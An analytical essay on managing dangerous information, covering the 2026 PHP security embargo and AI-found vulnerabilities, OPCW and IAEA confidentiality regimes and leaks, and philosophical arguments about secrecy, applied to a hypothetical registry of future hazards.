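About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of one critical flaw in 2024. Nobody knew at the time how to attack it, and every proposed fix had side effects. The security team made decisions by consensus, could not agree on a fix, and stopped and restarted work for months. The foundation calls this "a structural failure".

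On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was checking PHP with one of OpenAI's models, reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. The foundation made the fix its top priority and released it 71 days after Calif's report. The fix changed 390 files, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026).

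The fix had to be shared widely under embargo because the PHP project publishes only source code. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that other organisations package the code for users and needed the fix early. Cloud hosts also needed it early, as did firms such as Cloudflare that could block attacks on sites that were slow to update. One board member said that close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo.

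A group that large is hard to keep quiet for long. Suppose each vendor has a 0.05% chance per day of leaking something. If 100 vendors know for 60 days, the chance of at least one leak is 95%. If ten vendors know for the first 55 days and the other 90 join them only for the last five, the chance falls to 41%.

The PHP embargo was due to end on Thursday 22 October but broke two days early, when an anonymous post appeared. The post then vanished, but screenshots of it spread. Calif also posted a video of its attack by mistake, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP moved the release forward to Wednesday at 14:00 UTC. It could not release the fix sooner because distributors were still packaging it.

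Then Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, published repaired software more than six hours before everyone else, which let anyone compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other companies in the group had confirmed attacks, and that the rules allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working attack.

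Barnes sides with PHP, because somebody is always probing and an embargo that ended at the first attempt would never last. That seems right, though Chainguard's worry had some basis. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the release.

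Hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution, but the expected disaster did not follow. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) wrote on 30 October that the embargo had largely held, with no initial wave of mass hacks. Krazit (2026) was harsher in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writing that the process broke down "at the moment of truth". Both accounts fit an embargo that worked for ten weeks and failed in the last two days.

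It is less clear how much the embargo helped. Whittaker thinks luck played a part, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei was still asking whether the industry had overreacted (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

Lorenc also reports that on 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, with only the product's name and a hint of trouble to go on, Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. Announcements like Project Zero's now give attackers a similar starting point, and a registry entry that discloses a hazard but withholds its mechanism might do the same.

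### OpenAI's plan

On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described the PHP response and proposed a process for similar cases. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, summarises its five stages:

1. Maintainers (the people who look after the software), researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around it.
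2. Organisations that need a head start begin to prepare.
3. Governments join. For PHP these included the White House's Super Intelligence Force and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosts and operators.
5. After the release, everyone helps users install the fix.

An organisation's claim to early access depends on whom it protects, how long it needs and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each gets only the details its job requires, and maintainers make the final decision. This need-to-know system has published criteria, and it would have avoided some of the complaints about Spectre and Meltdown.

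The participants would reconsider the date if somebody exploited the flaw, news of it leaked, a public patch revealed it, or stalled repairs increased the danger. These conditions are sensible, but Chainguard and PHP disagreed about whether exploitation had begun, so the rules need to define exploitation and specify who decides. OpenAI has also left open how long embargoes should last. Without a default length, the plan loses much of the pressure that makes Project Zero's rule work.

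### Repair now sets the pace

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how far repair has fallen behind. A message on the Openwall (2026) site quotes its dashboard for 22 May, and *Policy Pulse* gives the totals for 26 August, the latest available here:

| | 22 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,300 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 421 |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 1,879 |

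Patching sped up over the summer to between three and four flaws a day, but Anthropic was reporting about seven. At that patching rate, clearing the August backlog would take about a year and a half even if no new reports arrived.

The newness of the reports only partly explains the low share of patches. By 26 August, maintainers had known about the first 1,596 flaws for at least 96 days. Even if every known patch fixed one of these, three-quarters of them had gone more than 90 days without a known patch. Some of those reports may have been mistaken, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling anybody.

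Other counts are lower. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, against 26,153 findings in total. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. The security writer Schneier objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details and that something about the data looks "fishy". His doubts are a reason for caution about how many of the findings are serious, but in every count, findings far outnumber fixes.

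A deadline puts pressure on a company that could fix a flaw but would rather not, but it does much less for volunteers who already have more reports than they can read. The PHP team went through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports in under four months, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic follows the usual convention of disclosing a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. If Anthropic had applied this policy strictly, it would have exposed many unpatched flaws by August. It now plans to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed, which is probably more useful.

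Installation is slow too. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch, partly because many run versions that PHP no longer supports. InfoQ reports that on release day operators struggled to work out whether they used PHP at all and how to tell whether the fix had arrived. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a related but less serious flaw became public two days later, and that users were still waiting for its patch on 19 November. In the meantime they could protect themselves by changing a setting.

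### When a registry should release an entry

An embargo works best when a fix exists and people can see when the fix is finished. PHP met the first condition but only partly met the second, and many entries in a registry of future hazards would meet neither. A threat to publish also wouldn't put pressure on anyone in particular, because an engineered disease has no manufacturer whose customers might leave, so the deadline has to bind the registry's custodian instead.

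Instead of setting a single date, a custodian could end the secrecy when a countermeasure is stockpiled, when somebody rediscovers the hazard, or when a fixed term ends without a new decision to keep the secret. These triggers might work as follows for the engineered wheat disease's mechanism field, which six people can read.

The custodian could set the trigger at a stockpile of 30,000 tonnes of resistant seed wheat, divided among varieties suited to the main growing regions. A tonne of seed yields very roughly 30 tonnes of grain, so the stockpile could become 27 million tonnes in two seasons, about enough to sow all the world's wheat fields. Inspectors could confirm that the stockpile was complete by weighing the seed and testing whether it sprouts.

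The stock would not save the first harvest. Suppose it raises the chance that defences are ready in time from 20% to 80%. In the earlier model, an attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining and using the idea if it is restricted and 2% if it is published. If the chance of ready defences is the same either way, secrecy prevents a loss of 0.8% of H before the stock exists and 0.2% afterwards, so it still has some value. To break even, publication would have to raise the chance of ready defences from 80% to 90%, perhaps by letting more laboratories check whether the resistance will last. Reaching 30,000 tonnes should therefore trigger a decision with a presumption of release, rather than automatic release.

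Suppose a university rediscovers the mechanism and publishes it in the third year, when little resistant seed exists. Attackers can now read it, so the custodian's silence mainly keeps breeders from preparing. The custodian should immediately give the whole field to breeders and plant-health agencies. After those groups have had a few weeks to act, it should publish what other defenders need.

A duplicate submission to the registry is weaker evidence, because the contributor may have told nobody else. It should bring the next review forward and perhaps admit a few more breeders. The rules should define both cases in advance, to avoid a dispute like the one over PHP. They should also require a check for leaks, since an insider who wanted the entry published could pass it to a friend, who would then claim to have found it independently.

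Suppose an entry's secrecy has a fixed term of five years. At the end of the term, nobody has rediscovered the mechanism, and seed banks hold 18,000 tonnes and are adding 6,000 a year. To renew the secrecy, reviewers who did not write the entry would have to sign a decision that gives a reason and a new end date. They would probably choose two more years, because the stock should be complete by then.

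If they miss the date, the field could go to an outside panel, which would have 90 days to renew its secrecy or release it. A missed date would then not automatically make the field public or keep it closed. Without enough members and money to handle the overdue fields, the backlog would shift to the panel.

Some hazards will never have a countermeasure, and decades may pass before anyone rediscovers them. For those, only the end of the fixed term can end the secrecy, and reviewers could keep renewing the term indefinitely. That may be right for a method of mass killing, but the custodian should publish how many terms ended each year and how many of those the reviewers renewed. If they renew every one, an outside auditor should read a sample of their reasons.

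## Holding dangerous information for many governments

If several governments shared the invented registry, its custodian would have to keep secrets for countries that distrust one another. Two international bodies already do this. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) holds declarations about chemical plants for 193 member states, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) holds reports on nuclear material from more than 180 countries. Their rules on how much one government may learn about another are nearly opposite.

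### What members of the chemical treaty may read

The OPCW's secrecy rules are part of the Chemical Weapons Convention itself. Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state it came from says so, or if the director-general judges that disclosure could harm that state or the working of the treaty. In its policy on confidentiality, the OPCW (2017) sorts such information into three grades:

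| Grade | Harm from disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a state, a company or a person | Routine correspondence, general reports on inspections |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection plans and reports, unpublished details of industrial processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, site plans, lists of customers |

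A state chooses the grade of its own declaration. The grade governs how people store and carry a document, but not who may read it. For staff, that depends on need-to-know.

Every member state automatically has a need to know what the others declare, because each must satisfy itself that the rest are obeying the treaty. The OPCW therefore routinely passes declarations of any classification to all of them. The OPCW (2025) mentions redacted versions sent out twice a year.

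The invented registry assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of a leak for each person. If each of the 193 governments had the same chance, an item sent to all of them would have an 85% chance of leaking within ten years.

The rules partly make up for this by limiting what inspectors collect. Inspectors ask only for what their task requires and may not write down unrelated things they see. They can read process diagrams and site plans at the plant, which keeps the documents locked up. They may have to change their clothes or leave equipment behind, because dust can reveal what a plant makes. At headquarters, staff store files as far as possible in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

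At the OPCW, each job description specifies what confidential information its holder may see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and the treaty's ban on disclosure continues after they leave. The organisation notifies a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to read confidential information about its territory. It records each time staff open a confidential file, and access to Highly Protected material requires written permission case by case.

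A registry could copy most of this, but not the rule for ending secrecy. Unless a state sets a time limit, its information stays classified indefinitely, and nobody can declassify it without the state's written consent. That rule is reasonable for a company's trade secrets, but in a registry it would let any contributor keep an entry closed forever.

The treaty provides a Confidentiality Commission to handle disputes. It has 20 members, four from each of five world regions. States nominate them, and the annual conference of member states appoints them for two years. The commission can hear a dispute between a state and the OPCW over a breach, or one between two states that choose to use it. It tries mediation first, usually through five of its members, one from each region. If that fails, it reports the facts and recommends next steps.

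The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page shows that members revised the commission's procedures in November 2022, but there seems to be no public record of it settling a real dispute. The annex also exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff, so a state whose secrets leak is unlikely to get compensation from the organisation.

### Hackers in the car park

In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's wifi network from a car park next to its headquarters. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia. It was also about to investigate a suspected chemical attack in Douma, near Damascus, that had killed dozens of people.

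The next day Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out part of a confidential laboratory report on the Skripal samples. This account comes from Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), an article by a long-standing critic of Russia's claims about Syria. Lavrov pointed to traces of the chemical BZ and suggested that it, not a Russian nerve agent, had poisoned the Skripals. The OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample it had sent to check the laboratories' work.

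Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* adds that Russia had obtained the report secretly and that its agents had been spying on the Swiss laboratory that wrote it. An accurate quotation from a secret file can mislead people who cannot see the rest. To correct the impression in this case, the OPCW had to reveal part of its testing method. A registry's leak plan should therefore specify which surrounding facts the custodian may release if somebody quotes an entry selectively.

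The attempted hack does not seem to have led to a new public rule on confidentiality. The OPCW has been moving more of its traffic to a secure electronic exchange for registered users, and in May 2026 it said it intended to distribute its annual verification report that way too (OPCW, 2026). States can still submit information by older methods, so the OPCW has to protect both routes.

### The Douma leaks

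A more damaging breach came from inside the OPCW. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma. Two months later a group of academics who disputed the attack published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He thought two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene. That October Brendan Whelan, a former inspector, told an invited panel in Brussels that the OPCW had manipulated the evidence, and WikiLeaks later published internal documents.

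OPCW's *Remarks of the Director-General at the Briefing for States Parties* (2019) dates the first sign of trouble with Henderson's document to March, two months before it appeared online. Investigators later interviewed 29 people. According to OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), Henderson consulted university professors against instructions and gave them a USB drive containing Highly Protected documents and images. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Whelan kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff after his contract ended. The investigators could not establish who gave the document to the website.

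The report also found that neither man had seen all the evidence. Henderson had no access to the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the work of three outside engineering experts, and Whelan left six months before the final report. Need-to-know rules left them with enough information to object but not enough to be sure they were right. Confidentiality then kept everyone else from judging the dispute.

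Russia and Syria, which had an interest in discrediting the finding, made use of this. A document circulated at the United Nations (2020) sets out the Russian ambassador's complaints, including that the OPCW had suppressed information and kept most of the experts who went to Douma from drafting the report. Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW asked formal questions about the leak investigation in a *Note Verbal* (2020). In 2023 a separate OPCW team concluded that at least one Syrian military helicopter had carried out the attack.

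The OPCW responded to the leaks with compulsory confidentiality training for all staff, who must confirm every year that they understand their duties. It also began comparing its rules with those of six other international organisations. In late 2025 a tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, found that the OPCW had not followed due process when it censured Whelan. Al-Bab reports that the tribunal awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had initially sought. Hardly anyone noticed the ruling until his supporters publicised it at the end of April 2026.

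The tribunal did not consider what happened in Douma, but some of those supporters treated the ruling as proof that the attack was staged. Whelan (2026) also presents the ruling as a broader vindication. He writes that he first took his concerns to the director-general, Fernando Arias, mainly about the omission of German toxicologists' opinions, and that Arias's reply addressed none of them. He quotes an internal message, which the OPCW gave the tribunal, that told staff "to not engage with this person". Whelan is not a neutral witness, and the OPCW could reasonably refuse to discuss secret evidence with someone who had left the organisation.

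Even so, the procedure gave one official too many jobs. The director-general has the final say on who needs to know something, opens and directs investigations into breaches, and decides the penalties. He can penalise former employees without consulting the disciplinary committee. In this case, the suspects had also been challenging a report issued under his authority. Somebody other than a registry's custodian should judge leaks, and readers who think an entry is wrong should be able to take the full file to a cleared outside panel. Some would still go to the press, but they could not claim it was their only option.

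### Naming a nerve agent in order to control it

The Skripal poisoning also made the OPCW's members decide how much to publish about a weapon. The chemical was one of the Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. In April 2018 the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but gave its name and structure only in a classified report to member states.

Governments had avoided discussing Novichoks for years. One of the Soviet chemists had revealed the programme in 1992, but leaked cables show that in 2009 American diplomats had instructions not to discuss his later account of it. A few years later, the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed.

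The treaty already banned these agents, because it forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But its strictest rules on declarations and inspections apply only to chemicals on a published list, Schedule 1. A government could keep a small stock of an unlisted agent without having to declare it under those rules. Customs officers and chemical companies work from lists, which had no entry for these agents.

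On 27 November 2019 the members agreed to add the new agents to the treaty's lists, the first change to them since the treaty took effect in 1997. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of chemicals. Russia, which denies poisoning the Skripals, proposed further additions. The changes took effect in June 2020.

In the earlier model, a is the chance that an attacker obtains and uses the idea, and d is the chance of a timely defence. Listing the agents probably increased a only slightly, because somebody had already used one in an English city and hostile states could presumably find out what it was. The list also describes broad families with a few examples, and doesn't explain how to make the agents or rank them by how well they work. Listing them increased d because laboratories, regulators and customs services could all prepare for the same named substances.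 The balance might have been different in 1990, when far fewer people knew that the agents existed.

A registry would face the same choice whenever control depends on people outside it. A supplier can check an order against a hidden database and refuse it without telling the customer why, but a government cannot fairly require a company to declare a substance without telling it which one. So for some entries, the custodian will have to publish part of what makes the hazard dangerous. The chemical list is a good model because it names the substances to control without explaining how to make them.

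### The nuclear agency's smaller circle

The IAEA's default is the opposite. Its agreements with most countries follow a model from the early 1970s. Under the model's fifth paragraph, the agency must take "every precaution" to protect secrets and may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The exceptions are its 35-country Board of Governors and staff who need the information for safeguards duties, who may receive only what the agency's work requires. The agency may publish summaries of a country's nuclear material only if the board decides to and the country agrees.

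Norway therefore does not routinely receive Japan's reports to the agency, only the agency's conclusion about whether all of Japan's material is accounted for. With the same 0.1% yearly chance of a leak per government, sharing an item with 35 governments instead of 193 would cut the risk of a leak over ten years from 85% to about 30%. But Norway cannot check the agency's conclusion against Japan's reports, whereas members of the chemical treaty can at least compare one another's declarations with what they know from other sources.

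Other paragraphs of the model protect the most sensitive material. A country can insist that inspectors read certain plant designs on its own premises, and can refuse to accept a particular inspector. A newer agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, gives inspectors more access but also requires a "stringent regime" of confidentiality, with rules on information handling, staff employment and breaches. The board must approve the regime and review it periodically. Inside the agency, the safeguards department gives staff access according to their duties and keeps its data on a network separate from the office network.

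### Iran's accusations

Iran has complained for two decades that the IAEA cannot keep its secrets, and it is right about the agency's confidential reports on Iran. These reports go to many governments, and journalists usually have them within hours. No rule for inspectors would stop these leaks, because the agency has to inform its board and any recipient could be the source.

Iran also makes the more serious charge that leaks have helped people kill its scientists. In January 2012 a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. An Iranian diplomat said that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors, and suggested that the killers had used information from the United Nations. In June 2025 Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents and accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of working closely with Israel. They also alleged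 that the agency had passed on scientists' names. Days later Israel attacked Iran and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

Grossi has denied taking sides, and Iran has not published evidence that would let outsiders confirm the agency was the source. In at least two cases, an attacker would not have needed a leak, because the Security Council had publicly named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi in a 2007 sanctions resolution. Fakhrizadeh was shot dead in 2020, and Abbasi died in the 2025 attacks. This does not clear the agency in the other cases, but harm is hard to trace to a particular leak when the same fact is available elsewhere.

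In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents. Rafael Grossi, its director general, said that this dated back some years. A government under inspection could use such documents to learn what inspectors suspect and prepare its answers. A registry's custodian should likewise expect some of its contributors to spy on it.

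Two IAEA inspectors took papers from Iran's Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna without permission. The agency called this an error that had not endangered the plant's security, but Iran withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors.

Iran has used the same right more broadly, removing about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country in 2023. Grossi protested that this damaged the agency's ability to do its job. In 2025, after the attacks, Iran passed a law suspending all cooperation. No new confidentiality rule settled the dispute. Letting contributors object to a reader is sensible, but if they can veto readers without giving a reason, they can remove the ones most likely to find a mistake.

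### Who may see a bomb design

Some information is too sensitive even for most IAEA inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may not help other countries make nuclear weapons, and the others may not seek or receive such help. An inspector from Sweden or Brazil who studied a bomb design could breach the purpose of the treaty, so in practice the agency gives this work to specialists from the five nuclear-weapon states. This would have excluded even Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian who led the agency from 1997 to 2009.

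The Security Council applied the same division to Iraq, with much less care. On 7 December 2002 Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. Council members had agreed that inspectors would remove dangerous passages before any government read it. But a day later the Council's president, the Colombian ambassador, let the United States take a complete copy and duplicate it for the other four permanent members, all of which are nuclear-weapon states. The ten elected members waited more than a week for an edited version of roughly 3,500 pages.

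Syria, then an elected member, objected strongly, Norway also complained, and Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, called the handling unfortunate. The editors had a good reason to withhold weapon instructions from countries without such weapons, but they also removed the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. Inspectors wanted those names kept secret so that suppliers would keep helping them. The deletion also spared some companies and governments embarrassment, but a German newspaper soon published many of the names. The Council does not appear to have written a general rule afterwards. Before an entry arrives, a registry should decide who will receive which version. It should also give a separate reason for each kind of deletion.

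Libya's case went better. When it gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, it had drawings and instructions for a bomb, bought from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The IAEA and the American and British governments disagreed about who should take charge of the dismantling. In January 2004 they agreed that the agency would verify and the two governments would remove the equipment. Agency specialists from nuclear-weapon states examined and sealed the design documents, which were then flown to the United States. The United States had little to learn from an old design, and the seal would show if anybody opened the package without the agency. Although this arrangement was made for one case, a registry could also have one body store a file and another control the seal.

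In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of computer files and papers that its police had seized from the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked with Khan's network. The material included bomb designs, and the IAEA supervised its destruction. The government argued that keeping such plans was dangerous and hard to reconcile with Switzerland's duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced the destruction only in May 2008.

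The magistrate investigating the Tinners had lost much of the evidence, and a parliamentary oversight committee later criticised the government for destroying more than it needed to. Then officials found copies of some of the papers in the federal prosecutors' archive. In June 2009 the government decided to destroy about 100 pages on weapon design but keep the rest, under guard, for the criminal case. It should probably have sorted the material page by page from the start. The copies also show that destruction is a weak safeguard. Khan's customers and suppliers had shared designs electronically, so nobody could be sure the Swiss set was the last.

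### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside

Inspectors sometimes need to learn one fact about a secret object and nothing else. Under a treaty to dismantle warheads, for example, they would need to confirm that the object going to the dismantling plant is a real warhead, without learning its design.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to do this with neutrons, particles that can pass through the object to detectors behind it. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector and 700 reach another, the country that owns it secretly loads the detectors in advance with counts of 700 and 300. After the test both show 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. If a fake let 500 neutrons through to each, the detectors would show 1,200 and 800.

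The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two identical sets of detectors. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on a warhead already known to be genuine and which to use on the object under test. If the owner has loaded one set for the genuine warhead and the other for the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will swap them and expose the fraud. After five rounds, the owner has about a 3% chance of escaping detection.

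Researchers tested the principle in 2016 on small arrangements of metal cubes, but no arms treaty has used it. It also requires one warhead that everybody accepts as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors pick at random from a missile on duty. A registry could use the general idea to let two governments check whether both had recorded the same DNA sequence, much as SecureDNA compares scrambled fragments. This would not work for entries in ordinary prose, because two accurate descriptions of the same idea may share no sentences.

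### Declared facts and imagined hazards

The OPCW and the IAEA mostly hold information about places and materials that exist, so inspectors can go and check it. Syria's government under Bashar al-Assad declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW has since heard of more than 100 others, according to Al-Bab, and its teams have visited more than 20 of them since March 2025, with the cooperation of a new government in Damascus. Syria may have been required to declare at least four of those. It has also handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. This kind of checking can eventually correct even a badly false declaration, but inspectors have no site to visit when a disease exists only in a biologist's notes.

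A declared plant also has an owner who can say which details are sensitive, complain about a leak or agree to publication. Nobody owns the idea of an engineered wheat disease, so a registry cannot rely on an owner's consent to decide how long to keep the idea secret. An entry about one country's weakness, such as its only port for grain imports, is closer to a declaration. For those entries, the custodian should follow the OPCW's example and tell the country before giving a new reader access.

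The rule for bomb designs is the least suited to a registry of future technologies. Inspectors from nuclear-weapon states can read bomb designs fairly safely because their governments have built such weapons for decades. No government has comparable experience with a newly imagined hazard, so every reader of the entry learns something new. Dividing the decryption key among several governments would not help once they had opened the file together.

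Governments that make declarations to the OPCW and the IAEA get some assurance in return that their rivals are not secretly arming. A government that thought of a devastating new weapon would get no such assurance by describing it to an international registry, and might prefer to keep the idea for itself. Sharing information is more attractive for hazards that threaten every contributor and that none of them could easily aim, such as a crop disease that would spread across borders, so an international registry could begin with those. Governments would be much less willing to share their best ideas for cyberweapons, which several of them already use.

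## Who has the right to decide who reads

An Ethiopian wheat farmer has more at stake in the invented registry than most of its 150 readers. If the mechanism of the engineered wheat disease leaks, somebody may use it to destroy the harvest. If it stays so secret that breeders never prepare, an attacker who works it out alone may still destroy the harvest. The custodian weighs these risks on the farmer's behalf. The farmer cannot agree or object in the ordinary way, because the reasons are in a registry field the farmer is not allowed to read.

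Showing everyone the field would end the secrecy, so something else has to replace consent. Most proposals let people judge the secrecy rules without seeing the protected information.

### Agreeing to a rule

Immanuel Kant suggested in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who would ruin a raid on the mafia by announcing its date, even though the raid may be just. They could still announce that they carry out surprise raids, so the test works better on general rules than on single decisions. A custodian could likewise announce that only people working on a defence may read how a hazard works. But an unfair rule can also pass the test, because a powerful enough custodian could announce it and still enforce it.

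The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that some acts are right only if they stay secret, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A custodian who agreed might keep the registry's existence secret, since spies cannot target a file they have never heard of. But then no outsider could notice if the custodian was wrong.

Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, draw on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who asked which rules people could reasonably reject. Nobody could reasonably reject a ban on bomb-making instructions if the ban is too narrow for a government to use against its critics. Evans and colleagues would therefore allow the most intrusive restrictions on research only if they serve a compelling interest, are closely fitted to it, and are the least restrictive means available. Closing the mechanism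 field in the wheat disease entry would probably meet this test, but closing the whole entry would not, because a narrower restriction would serve the same interest.

The farmer might well accept such a rule. But agreeing to a rule is different from knowing that the custodian follows it.

### Who has to justify the secret

In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok treats secrecy as neutral in itself. It protects ballots and private life, and Time's *The Public Life of Secrecy* reports her view that its purposes make it good or bad. She is much more suspicious of secrecy in public life. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, she warns that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse". When people with power over others claim a right to secrecy, Bok puts the burden of justifying it on them.

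The registry's custodian would have to justify closing each of the 200 closed fields, while the other 800 could be opened without justification. This is a good default, but it does not settle who judges the custodian's justifications, and the burden is very light if the custodian's own staff do.

The political scientist Dennis Thompson argued that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on democratic values, as *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* notes. Voters may want their government to do things that only work in secret. He proposed keeping the content secret but opening the decision to keep it secret, and the rules for doing so, to public debate.

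A registry could meet Thompson's condition by publishing a page or two of rules. These might require the custodian to close only descriptions of how a hazard works, admit readers only for a documented task, and review every closed field within five years. A parliament could then debate whether five years is too long without learning how any of the hazards work. The American framework for testing AI models under Executive Order 14409 fails the condition because the government has kept the rules secret too.

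In *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018), Mokrosinska argues that a democratic state's right to rule includes a right to keep some things secret, and she objects to treating secrecy as a regrettable exception to democracy. On her view, the authority to classify information does not depend on the merits of each secret, just as citizens can have a duty to obey a law they disagree with. She still thinks governments must be accountable, and she denies that they have a right to privacy against their own citizens.

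If she is right, an elected government can claim authority to run a registry in a way that a company or charity cannot. But that authority covers only its own citizens. An American election gives nobody authority over a farmer in Ethiopia, and most of the people threatened by the hazards in a registry would live outside the country that ran it.

### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen calls a secret deep when a small group of similar officials hides the fact that the secret exists, so outsiders cannot check or influence how the group uses it. A secret is shallow when citizens know that something is being withheld and can roughly guess what it is. Depth depends on how many people know the secret, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

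Suppose the registry's custodian announces nine compartments and conceals a tenth, whose 15 readers all work for one intelligence agency. The other 135 readers offer no protection, because they don't know the tenth compartment exists. Replacing three of the 15 with a public-health doctor, a lawyer and a plant breeder would do more good than adding another 15 intelligence officers. As Pozen observes, the circle of people who know a secret does not always have to be large, but it should be diverse.

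Even when a registry's rules are public, people may not suspect what kinds of secrets it keeps. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government had military secrets, but they had no reason to expect these to include radiation experiments on human subjects. People who accept a registry of future hazards might be just as surprised to learn that its custodian was paying a laboratory to test whether one of them worked. The rules should therefore cover what the custodian may do with an entry as well as who may read it.

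Pozen also explains that courts and information requests are little help against deep secrets, because someone has to ask first and nobody can ask for a document without some idea that it exists. He mentions Sweden, where departments list their documents in an official register. A registry could publish a numbered list without titles, showing only, for example, that entry 137 has one closed field due for review in 2029. If the review was late, anybody could complain about entry 137 without knowing what was in it. Updating the list only once a year would make it harder to connect a new number with a recent discovery.

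The custodian would sometimes have to refuse to confirm or deny that the registry had an entry on a particular hazard. If the custodian refused only when there was an entry, the refusal would reveal that it existed. The custodian should therefore give this reply for every hazard whose existence field might be closed, and the published rules should explain this.

### Why the usual overseers fall short

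Published rules do not remove the problem Rahul Sagar describes in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). To find out whether officials are abusing secrecy, somebody has to see the secrets, and then the public has to trust that person instead. Sagar examines the American candidates for this role and finds all of them inadequate.

Judges usually defer to the officials they are supposed to check. The Claremont Review of Books describes a 1980 case in which the CIA refused to reveal what it had paid private lawyers, arguing that an analyst could infer the size of a covert operation from the bill. The court accepted this, saying it lacked the expertise to disagree. A judge would probably find it even harder to contradict a biologist about an engineered disease.

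Legislators have the opposite difficulty, since they may understand a problem but be unable to act on it. Posner notes in *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This* that a few members of Congress knew about torture under President Bush and about the NSA's surveillance. They could object privately, but the executive branch could ignore them, and telling the public might have been a crime. Sagar adds that voters cannot see what briefed legislators do, so the legislators come under suspicion too.

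Sagar therefore relies on leaks, but reluctantly, because leakers and journalists answer to nobody and the public cannot always tell which leaks to believe. Aftergood (2014), reviewing *Secrets and Leaks*, lists Sagar's conditions for a justified leak. It must reveal an abuse of authority, rest on clear evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety and be as limited as possible. The leaker should also act openly, except when exposing gross wrongdoing.

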